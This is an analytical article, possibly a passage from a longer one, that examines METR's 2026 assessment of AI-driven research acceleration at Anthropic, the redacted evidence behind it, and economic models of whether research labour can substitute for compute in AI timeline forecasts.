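METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and other sets of benchmarks, and with certain models left out. 80,000 Hours reports that almost every version still gave an acceleration of about two. But every version compares Anthropic with its own past, so these checks can't show whether Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow.

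The range from 1.3 to 3 reflects what most of the METR staff on the project came to believe after weighing the index with everything else they saw, and it is not a confidence interval. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text, says a marked acceleration seemed surprising to them because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. Other inputs would probably have to increase remarkably to produce one. It also acknowledges continuing disagreement within the team.

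### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic has bought more computing power, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes one large expense in the third quarter of 2026. But that spending cannot explain an acceleration that began in October 2025, and purchases would grow every quarter even if compute grew at a constant exponential rate.

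METR does not think a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough explains why the acceleration lasted, though any of them could have started it. AI use fits the timing better, because Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at about the time the scores began to rise faster. Researchers at Anthropic also told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas. One said people had found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked.

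This public evidence is thin on its own. Impressions from interviews are unreliable, and several other things changed at AI companies in late 2025. Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure from the published report.

The 80% also describes the acceleration in October 2026, not over the whole year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since then. This agrees with Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, which rose well above the company's earlier trend in April 2026. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes the system card, in which Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that AI models had not significantly helped with the advances. The most visible jump in the record is therefore poor evidence that AI speeds up research, even if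 METR is right about October.

METR's figures imply that AI's additional help makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, somewhat less than the headline acceleration of 1.9 times. The increase is 0.9 times the old pace, and AI's additional help accounts for 80% of it, or 0.72. Without that help, progress would be 1.18 times as fast as before, and 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6. The same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.1 over METR's range of 1.3 to 3. These figures exclude the help researchers already got from AI in the earlier period.

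### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and let METR publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the removed material. The conclusions did depend on that material, which included a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, such as its analysis of what might hold back further progress.

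Outsiders can therefore examine the argument from index scores, but they have to take much of the argument about AI's contribution on trust. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even the full evidence was inconclusive, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

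Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day of publication. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the exact causes of the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that the size of AI's effect is hard to determine.

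METR saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### A steeper trend or a single jump

Toby Ord interprets the index scores differently. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-time gain. After allowing for this gain, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

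His reading requires a jump worth about six months, because a year at 1.9 times the old pace brings about 23 months of progress and a year at 1.4 times brings 17. Benjamin Todd found that Mythos Preview represented six months of progress in two months, which put it only four months ahead of trend. Subtracting those four months from 23 leaves 19 months of progress in a year, or about 1.6 times the old pace. This estimate is rough, because a fitted slope depends on every model and not only on the first and last.

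Ord's reading is compatible with METR's finding about compute, because training compute can grow at a steady average rate even if the amount used for successive models rises in large steps. Anthropic also had to learn how to make good use of a model as large as Mythos Preview, and Zvi regards the renewed ability to increase model size as itself a change of trend.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied to Ord that the index scores were the evidence Anthropic left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. The reply is reasonable, but the case for a twofold acceleration then depends on evidence that outsiders cannot see. The public scores alone support an acceleration factor between 1.4 and 1.9.

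METR notes that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would also exaggerate the acceleration since then. If that earlier pace was 20% below normal, progress is now 1.5 times the normal pace rather than 1.9 times. When Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's index, Claude models went from well behind OpenAI's to slightly ahead, which looks more like catching up than a general acceleration.

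METR agrees that the acceleration looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models. It says this may be because Anthropic was catching up or because other developers tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. Zvi also thinks Anthropic's own earlier models are the right comparison, because Claude models had consistent weaknesses on the index and a model that overcomes them is a real improvement.

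### What well-specified tasks leave out

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks because most of the work in the index is easy to check. Real software work often has requirements that no test covers. In March 2026, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*. A model could improve quickly at passing tests while the share of its work that people accept rises more slowly.

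The index may also miss real progress, since its growth has sometimes understated the growth of AI's effects outside benchmarks. METR points out that scores on mathematics benchmarks have not sped up much, even though AI has begun to contribute to famous unsolved problems. Restricting the index to well-specified tasks therefore adds uncertainty in both directions.

Most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from AI assisting researchers. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic described early signs of such contributions, and METR expects them to become more important soon. If they do, the speed-up will be larger than the one measured in October.

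The report changed several informed forecasters' minds. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026 and said he had been seriously wrong. Zvi was less surprised, because Anthropic's own documents had already suggested something similar. Their reactions do not independently confirm the report, since both had to rely on METR's reading of evidence they could not see.

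### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to be monitoring its internal AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. By November it had reported that its models had crossed the threshold. The published estimates changed less than this suggests:

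| Date | Statement or estimate | Acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Less than 2 |
| Same period | METR's calculation from Anthropic's private figures | 1.97 |
| September | System card of Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Before METR's report | System card of Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| After METR's report | Anthropic's stock-market filing | Threshold crossed |

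METR reviewed both the public August report and a private version, and judged that the public one understated the acceleration. Values of 1.97 and 1.2 are both less than 2, but they have very different implications. The interval also ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data could not establish whether progress was above or below 2.

Anthropic's September statement was about a *sustained* acceleration. Later internal models added evidence on this by continuing the steeper trend after Mythos Preview, so a single jump explains less of the rise. METR also considered evidence other than the index, but the redactions hide how much this added.

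Anthropic claimed more in its filing than METR measured. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic based its conclusion partly on the current pace and partly on its expectations for its next models, and it was still evaluating the implications. The result also depends on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part due to AI. On METR's central figures, total progress is close to twofold, but AI's additional help accounts for a factor of only about 1.6.

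McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks of METR's report. He said it would cover the speed of progress, the company's position relative to its safety policy, and new security measures.

### Why a productive researcher is not a faster laboratory

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the twofold gain METR estimated. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

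METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Employees answered with little effort, and individual productivity is not the same as the speed of the whole company. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

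Even an accurate 12-fold gain would speed up progress much less than 12-fold. The size of the reduction depends on whether AI acts more like extra researchers, who duplicate some of each other's work, or like faster ones. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions imply that multiplying the number of researchers by x speeds up software progress by x^0.3, while making each researcher x times as fast speeds it up by about x^0.5. If the half of AI progress that they don't attribute to software continues at its old pace, the immediate effects are:

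| Gain in productivity | Overall progress if AI acts like extra researchers | Overall progress if AI makes researchers faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 1.1 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 6-fold | 1.4 times as fast | 1.7 times as fast |
| 12-fold | 1.6 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |

The staff reports are thus compatible with METR's estimate, but they don't confirm it. A sixfold gain would fit the estimate too, so the polls could be wrong by a factor of two without contradicting it. The calculation also assumes that the reported gain applies to all research work, but employees may have been thinking mainly of tasks that suit AI.

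### Trials with and without AI

METR's randomised trial from early 2025 shows that people can badly misjudge their own productivity. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers used models from early 2025 and knew their projects so well that AI had less to contribute. But their misjudgement still matters for surveys. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as productive, when it had made them 0.84 times as productive, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.5.

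METR began a larger trial later in 2025, but the design had stopped working well by the time METR reported new data on developer speed in February 2026. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Others took part but held back tasks they wanted to use AI for. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

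Holding back tasks can have a large effect. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI saves half the time on 30% of them and 10% on the rest. The average saving is 22%, but if the developer submits only the other 70% of tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10%. The refusals also lower the measured saving if the people who benefit most from AI are the least willing to give it up.

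In METR's raw results, returning participants took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR did not consider these estimates reliable because of the selection, and the true savings were probably larger. A trial that forbids AI on randomly chosen tasks becomes harder to run as AI becomes more useful, which is one reason to look at what researchers produce instead.

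### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, argues that coding agents alone have therefore plausibly made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

The argument depends on how researchers combine code with other work. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of planning and interpretation. Even if AI did all the coding, they could at most double both their output and the amount of code they use, because planning and interpretation would take as long as before. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests that researchers substitute code for other work, perhaps by testing several ideas instead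 of thinking longer about which one to test.

Under a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for this kind of substitution, research output is multiplied by 8^s, where s is the share of working time spent on coding. Output doubles if s is one third and rises 2.8-fold if s is one half.

Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same purpose, the real increase in code is fourfold rather than eightfold, and the gain in research output falls to between 1.6-fold and 2-fold. The company may also now merge code that previously wasn't worth writing by hand. The eightfold count is much more reliable than a poll, but estimating research productivity from it requires assumptions that can't be tested with the count alone. Productivity must then be converted into progress, and at these values the table above gives an overall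 speed-up well below twofold.

### How much research AI leads

Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude "leads" work when it does it largely from start to finish while people supervise. The estimates are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The share of projects led by AI rose quickly partly because the measure has a cut-off. A model that does most of a project but needs help at two points does not count as leading it. If the next model needs help at only one point, many projects can start to count as AI-led at once, even though AI's contribution to each has risen only slightly.

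The share of research that Claude leads also doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% required no human time, researchers could put 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as much effort into everything else. Supervising Claude's work reduces this gain, but AI also helps with the other 74%, which adds to the total. The 26% figure is compatible with METR's finding about autonomy, because Claude can lead a quarter of the work without leading the parts that matter most for training.

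In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI's success rates suggest that the system is unreliable. Extending the curve fitted to OpenAI's October data gives a success rate of about 18% on tasks of three working days. According to Help Net Security, people also had to intervene in more than half of the successful attempts at tasks of four to eight hours.

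An unreliable agent can still save time if its failures are quick to recognise. Suppose a task would take a researcher 24 hours, setting up the agent and checking its result takes two, and the agent succeeds 18% of the time. Trying the agent first saves 0.18 × 24 − 2 = 2.3 hours on average, or about 10%. If checking and correction take five hours, trying the agent takes more time than it saves. Without figures for supervision time, we can therefore infer little about the research speed-up from OpenAI's announcement.

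### Comparing agents and people by cost

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget up to which AI agents make at least as much progress on a research problem as human researchers who spend the same amount. Tom Cunningham discusses measures of this kind in a July 2026 note on how agents' performance changes with spending.

METR applied the expenditure horizon to the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. METR estimates that each 1% gain in speed takes 16 hours of human work, which would cost $1,600 at $100 an hour. If agents levelled off after a 5% gain, for example, people could match them with 80 hours of work, so the expenditure horizon would be about $8,000.

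The measure has two advantages over a time horizon. Research problems have no fixed end, so a strong model can't exhaust the task set as easily. The measure also accounts for the cost of running agents, which matters when a company decides whether to give them more work. If better models levelled off only after a 10% gain, the horizon in the example would double to $16,000.

But the contest covers a narrow part of AI research. A computer can measure each improvement in minutes, while testing a new idea at a frontier developer may take thousands of chips for weeks. Agents in the contest can also build on a long public record of what earlier contestants tried. In April 2026, METR classified the human and agent contributions in that record to see what public contests can reveal about the speed of AI research. Agents reach their limit on the speedrun after a few thousand dollars, which fits METR's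 view that AI at Anthropic is a very useful assistant but cannot yet replace researchers on the most important work.

### From Anthropic's index to time horizons

If the past relation between index points and doublings of the time horizon holds, horizons would double 1.9 times as often when scores rise 1.9 times as fast. That would shorten the doubling time from the 113 days measured between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 to about 60 days.

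The best horizons have grown much more slowly than that. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. If the best horizon had doubled every 60 days from then on, it would have reached about 145 hours by early September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. METR reportedly estimates that model's horizon at about 40 hours. The best score on Epoch AI's index also rose at a steady pace through the summer of 2026.

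Anthropic's acceleration can be real without appearing in either record. If the company started behind its competitors, it could improve faster for a year while the industry's best models kept improving at their old pace. Its newest models are also unreleased, so they don't yet affect the public record. Anthropic's index may also contain more of the coding and agent tasks on which its models improved most. METR has not assessed any other developer this way, so it is unknown whether AI speeds up research at OpenAI or Google by a similar factor.

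METR's assessment is good evidence that AI has begun to affect the speed of research at one leading developer, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect. It doesn't yet justify a shorter doubling time for time horizons in general. If Anthropic's internal models, once released, have time horizons well above a trend that doubles every three and a half months, and competitors' models follow, the acceleration extends beyond one company's index.

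## Can more research effort replace computing power?

Automated research makes research labour plentiful but doesn't add chips. In Whitfill and colleagues' main forecast, only experiments improve algorithms, so extra researchers cannot make up for slower growth in compute. Davidson and Houlden hold compute fixed and still expect automated researchers to make software progress several times faster. The two groups make very different assumptions about how far better ideas, planning and code can replace experiments that a developer lacks the chips to run.

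### When only half of the work speeds up

Suppose researchers spend 50 days of a 100-day project writing code and the other 50 waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and the waiting stays the same, the project takes 5 + 50 = 55 days, so research runs 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would run only twice as fast. If coding had filled 90 of the 100 days, the same tenfold gain would make research 5.3 times as fast.

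This calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. If coding took little time, they would probably do more of it, for example by writing several small tests to find out which large experiment is worth running. The more such changes help, the less the waiting slows their research.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Here, it is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, if the company wants to produce the same amount of research at the lowest cost. The elasticity is high if compute can easily do the work of researchers and zero if research needs the two in fixed proportions.

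Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula with a constant elasticity:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is compute for research, L is labour, and γ is the weight of compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

If both inputs start at 1 with equal weights and σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2 / (1/K + 1/L). Ten times as much labour with the same compute then gives 2 / (1 + 0.1) = 1.8 times as much research effort. That is the result of the coding example, because the arithmetic is the same. Unlimited labour at most doubles research effort. The table shows research effort at fixed compute for other elasticities:

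| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |

Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but the ceiling can be high. With equal weights and an elasticity of σ, it is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 512 when σ is 0.9. Research might run into some other limit long before that.

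The elasticity also determines whether plentiful labour has a level effect or a rate effect. Suppose compute for research doubles every year, while AI makes labour grow tenfold a year:

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research effort after 1 year | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| After 2 years | 7.7 | 20 |
| After 3 years | 15.9 | 89 |
| Growth in the third year | 2.1-fold | 4.5-fold |

If labour had only kept pace with compute, research effort would have reached 8 after three years. At an elasticity of 0.5, the extra labour doubles that figure, and research effort then grows barely faster than compute. At an elasticity of 1, research effort keeps growing 4.5-fold a year.

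The effect of a slowdown in compute growth therefore depends heavily on the elasticity. If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year and the elasticity is 1, labour has to grow by an extra factor of two each year to keep research effort on its old path. AI could plausibly supply that extra labour. If the elasticity is 0.5, no rate of labour growth can keep research effort on that path for long. In both cases the final training runs also grow more slowly, and labour can make up for that only by improving algorithms faster than before.

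The condition that r must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity below 1, algorithms can improve explosively on fixed compute only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms get better. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Two estimates from the same companies

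To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. If a company keeps its research costs as low as possible, the formula implies

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

H is the number of staff, so σ is the slope of a line through the data. The researchers had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They took staff numbers from the data provider PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, compute prices from chip rental rates, and wages from financial statements, job postings and salary websites.

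The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58. Compute per employee rose much faster than the relative price of compute fell, as one would expect if the two are good substitutes.

The second version of the model counts experiments instead of arithmetic operations. Its premise is that a useful experiment has to grow along with the best models, because a test on a tiny model may be a poor guide to a huge one. The number of experiments a company can afford is then

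experiments = x × (research compute / training compute)

If researchers can learn what they need from a model trained with a thousandth of the compute of the largest training run, x is 1,000. When the number of experiments was used instead of raw compute, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity isn't possible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

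An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while compute per researcher and the size of the largest training run both grow 100-fold. A 100-fold rise in compute per researcher with a tenfold fall in its price implies an elasticity of 2. But an experiment at a fixed fraction of the largest run now takes 100 times as much compute, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. Each researcher still runs as many experiments as before despite that tenfold rise in price, which implies an elasticity of zero.

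The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would be harmless, but a change in the ratio over time would distort both estimates. It could distort the second severely, because a constant ratio means that the number of experiments never changed. The second version fits the data better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, but this is weak support for it because the assumed ratio puts training compute on both sides of the equation.

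The first version also has a problem. If raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero.

Better data on how companies use their chips would help. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. But even with a full record of past years, an elasticity estimated from that record may not hold once research is automated. Compute per employee rose throughout the period that Whitfill and Wu studied, whereas automated research would make labour plentiful relative to compute.

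### What researchers can learn from small experiments

Whitfill and Wu treat x, the gain from extrapolating, as a constant, but it would rise if AI researchers became better at extrapolating. If a developer that had needed tests at a thousandth of full scale learned to rely on tests at a ten-thousandth, it could run ten times as many on the same chips. That would help research as much as having ten times the compute for experiments, even if labour and experiments were perfect complements.

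Choosing experiments better would also help. If one idea in 20 works, and researchers learn to reject enough of the bad ones in advance that one in five of the ideas they test works, they make four times as many discoveries with the same compute. More efficient code would let them run more experiments on the same chips. If developers used 40% of a chip's theoretical capacity in reinforcement learning instead of 10%, they could run four times as many. AI systems have begun to make gains of this kind. Whitfill and Wu give a small example, in which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent found algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

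The last two gains have limits, because at best every tested idea works and every chip runs at full capacity. Labour may therefore replace compute easily at first and less easily later, although the formula assumes the same elasticity throughout.

Some results may also appear only at large scale. Researchers limited to models the size of GPT-2, for example, might have dropped the idea of training models to reason. But small experiments can sometimes reveal effects of scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale. A single small test would have badly understated this advantage, but the researchers detected its growth by comparing very small models of several sizes.

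Better algorithms don't let developers run more frontier-scale experiments either, because they make experiments and final training runs more productive by the same amount. If developers use the gain to train more capable models, an experiment at a given fraction of the largest run takes as many chips as before.

### AI researchers use chips too

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Suppose a developer used half of its research chips to run AI researchers that did ten times as much work as its human staff. Total labour would be 11 times as high, but compute for experiments would halve. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them, research effort would be √(0.5 × 11) = 2.3 times as high, compared with 3.3 times if the AI labour needed no chips.

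At an elasticity of 0.5, the same decision would make research about 4% slower than with no AI researchers at all. The developer would do best to give them only 14% of its chips, which would make research 1.4 times as fast. Better algorithms can reduce the number of chips AI researchers need, but the remaining experiments would still limit how fast research can go.

### A project with a tenth of the compute

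These effects combine when a developer has much less compute. If two developers have the same models and algorithms, but one has a tenth of the other's compute and both amounts stay fixed from now on, the smaller developer runs a tenth as many experiments and AI researchers and does a tenth as much final training.

The smaller developer keeps its existing models and can go on training them, so it loses no capability at the start. Measured in effective compute, its progress is at first ten times slower, because it adds training at a tenth of the rate. The difference in speed then narrows somewhat. The smaller developer takes longer to reach any given capability, and by the time it does, it has found better algorithms than its rival had at the same capability, so each operation in its training runs achieves more.

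If research effort depends on compute by a constant elasticity, the slowdown settles at

slowdown = (d × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

Here d is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and β again sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If d is 4, progress is 6.3 times slower when β is 1 and 4.8 times slower when β is 0.25. The slowdown always lies between d and 10, and the faster ideas get harder to find, the closer it is to 10.

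A modified version of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress as AI takes over research, gives a median slowdown of about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5- to 8-fold. When the smaller developer reaches the same capability as its rival, its algorithms are about 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's at the median. If the cut comes two years before AI can take over coding, the median slowdown is about fivefold.

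These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions about experiments. During the period of automated research, research effort in the model depends almost entirely on experiment compute, and the strength of that effect comes from a poll of AI researchers. The sixfold slowdown follows from that assumption, so it isn't evidence for it. The simulations also represent progress as one continuous training run. If some advances require training a new model from scratch, the smaller developer would fall further behind.

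A higher elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiments would help the smaller developer only if the labour came from people, or from AI systems that had come to need less compute to run. Once AI does all the research, a cut in total compute reduces labour and experiments in the same proportion, so there is no spare labour to replace the missing experiments.

A tenfold shortfall in compute could build up gradually. If a developer's compute grows 2.2-fold a year (about the rate implied by the smallest of OpenAI's recent spending plans) instead of fourfold, then after a little under four years it will have a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had.

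### Is Anthropic running short of compute for experiments?

Anthropic is the only developer where outsiders have looked for such limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no sign that a shortage of experiment compute or another significant bottleneck would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But METR is "not confident in our current assessment" (quoted in The Indian Express) and says it may be missing important bottlenecks (quoted by Zvi).

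The finding is some evidence against an imminent halt, but little evidence about whether labour can replace compute. As long as Anthropic's compute grows as fast as it has recently, research effort could keep rising quickly even if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is low, because the ceiling set by compute would also rise.

Extra compute may explain part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Counting that compute separately lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to below 50%. A rough calculation splits the 80% between labour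 and compute in the ratio 55 to 45, which leaves 44% for AI.

This is compatible with METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, because compute for experiments can grow faster even if training compute does not. The split between AI and compute is partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic added the compute only because AI had made it more useful, one could credit AI with the whole gain.

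Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of 1, so labour can replace compute without limit, but with diminishing returns. Kwa (2026) thinks coding agents have plausibly more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. If they have doubled it, the formula implies that software progress is 1.5 times as fast at constant compute. Doubling the speed of progress without more compute would take 3.5 times as much labour.

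The elasticity would matter a great deal at the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff now report. If researchers really are 12 times as productive, an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights implies that research effort is 1.85 times its level without AI, close to the ceiling of 2. Doubling productivity from there would add only 4% at constant compute, compared with 46% under Greenblatt's formula.

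## What the views predict when they are combined

Growth in compute could slow and AI could speed up research, both within a few years. Forecasters who agree on the size of each effect can still predict dates years apart if they combine the two differently.

### One example under several assumptions

Suppose the best time horizon is 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is 3.4 doublings away. The table gives illustrations, not forecasts, of how long those doublings would take under different assumptions.

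| Assumption | Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trend since 2023 continues | 131 days | 15 months |
| Slower compute growth halves the growth rate | 262 days | 29 months |
| AI research multiplies the growth rate by 1.9 | 69 days | under 8 months |
| Both of these happen | 138 days | 15 months |
| Compute growth halves, but algorithms still improve threefold a year | 182 days | 20 months |
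| The gain from agent training ends, and growth returns to the 2019 to 2025 pace | 207 days | 23 months |

The factor of 1.9 is METR's estimate for Anthropic's benchmark scores, so the third row assumes the best horizons in the whole industry speed up by the same factor. The estimate also depends on how METR models question difficulty. Other assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. In the example, that range gives 5 to 13 months.

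The fourth row assumes that the two effects multiply. AI speeds up horizon growth 1.9 times and slower compute growth halves it, which gives 0.95, so the effects almost cancel out. But suppose that compute grows fourfold a year and that AI achieves the 1.9 by speeding up algorithmic progress alone, from threefold to 28-fold a year. If compute growth then falls to twofold and algorithms keep their new pace, horizons still grow 1.6 times as fast as before, and the one-month horizon arrives in nine months. If extra AI labour stops helping once experiments run short, it arrives in closer to 29 months.

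The order of events also matters. If AI speeds up research now and compute growth slows only six months later, the one-month horizon arrives after about nine months, even if the effects multiply. A compute slowdown that begins in 2029 comes too late to affect any row.

GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after Mythos Preview, and its reported 40-hour horizon allows an early check on these rows. From a start of 16 hours, the unchanged trend gives 35 hours by then, the 1.9-fold speed-up gives 72 hours, and the halved growth rate gives 24 hours. The reported horizon is closest to the unchanged trend, although both measurements are uncertain.

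### Three published models

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, simulates all of these forces together in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, is a simplified version of that model. Whitfill and colleagues built a web tool from their compute model.

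| Model | What the user sets | Treatment of compute | AI's help with research | Forecast when published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model | 33 values | Growth slows, which limits both training and experiments | AI takes over coding, then the choice of experiments | Full automation of coding in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
| METR's simpler model | 8 values | 2.6-fold yearly growth until 2029, then slower | AI automates a rising share of tasks, but never all | 99% of AI research automated in 2032 |
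| Web tool | Future compute, in operations or dollars | Determines the growth of horizons | None | One-month horizon in 2033 on OpenAI's 2025 spending plan |

The AI Futures Model starts from METR's trend. The user chooses the time horizon at which an AI system would be an "automated coder", meaning that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The model converts this horizon into the effective compute needed to reach it, then simulates how quickly effective compute grows as developers add chips and staff and as AI speeds up coding.

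Faster coding helps less and less, because the developer still has limited compute for experiments. The next stage depends on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. It ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researchers in taste and makes all human researchers obsolete. After that, AI systems improve themselves. With Lifland's settings, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

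Kwa's simpler model needs only three equations:

research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

growth rate of software efficiency = research output / S^β

f = σ(v × ln(C × S / E))

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, S is software efficiency and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating 99% of tasks gives each remaining task 100 times as much human labour. If α is 0.2, within the range Kwa considers, that raises research output only 2.5-fold. As before, the higher β is, the faster ideas become harder to find.

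The last equation gives the share of tasks AI can automate with a given amount of effective compute. E is the amount at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share rises from there. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. If 1/v is 3, going from 50% to 99% takes a million times as much effective compute. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software fivefold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year and increases a million-fold in a little over five years.

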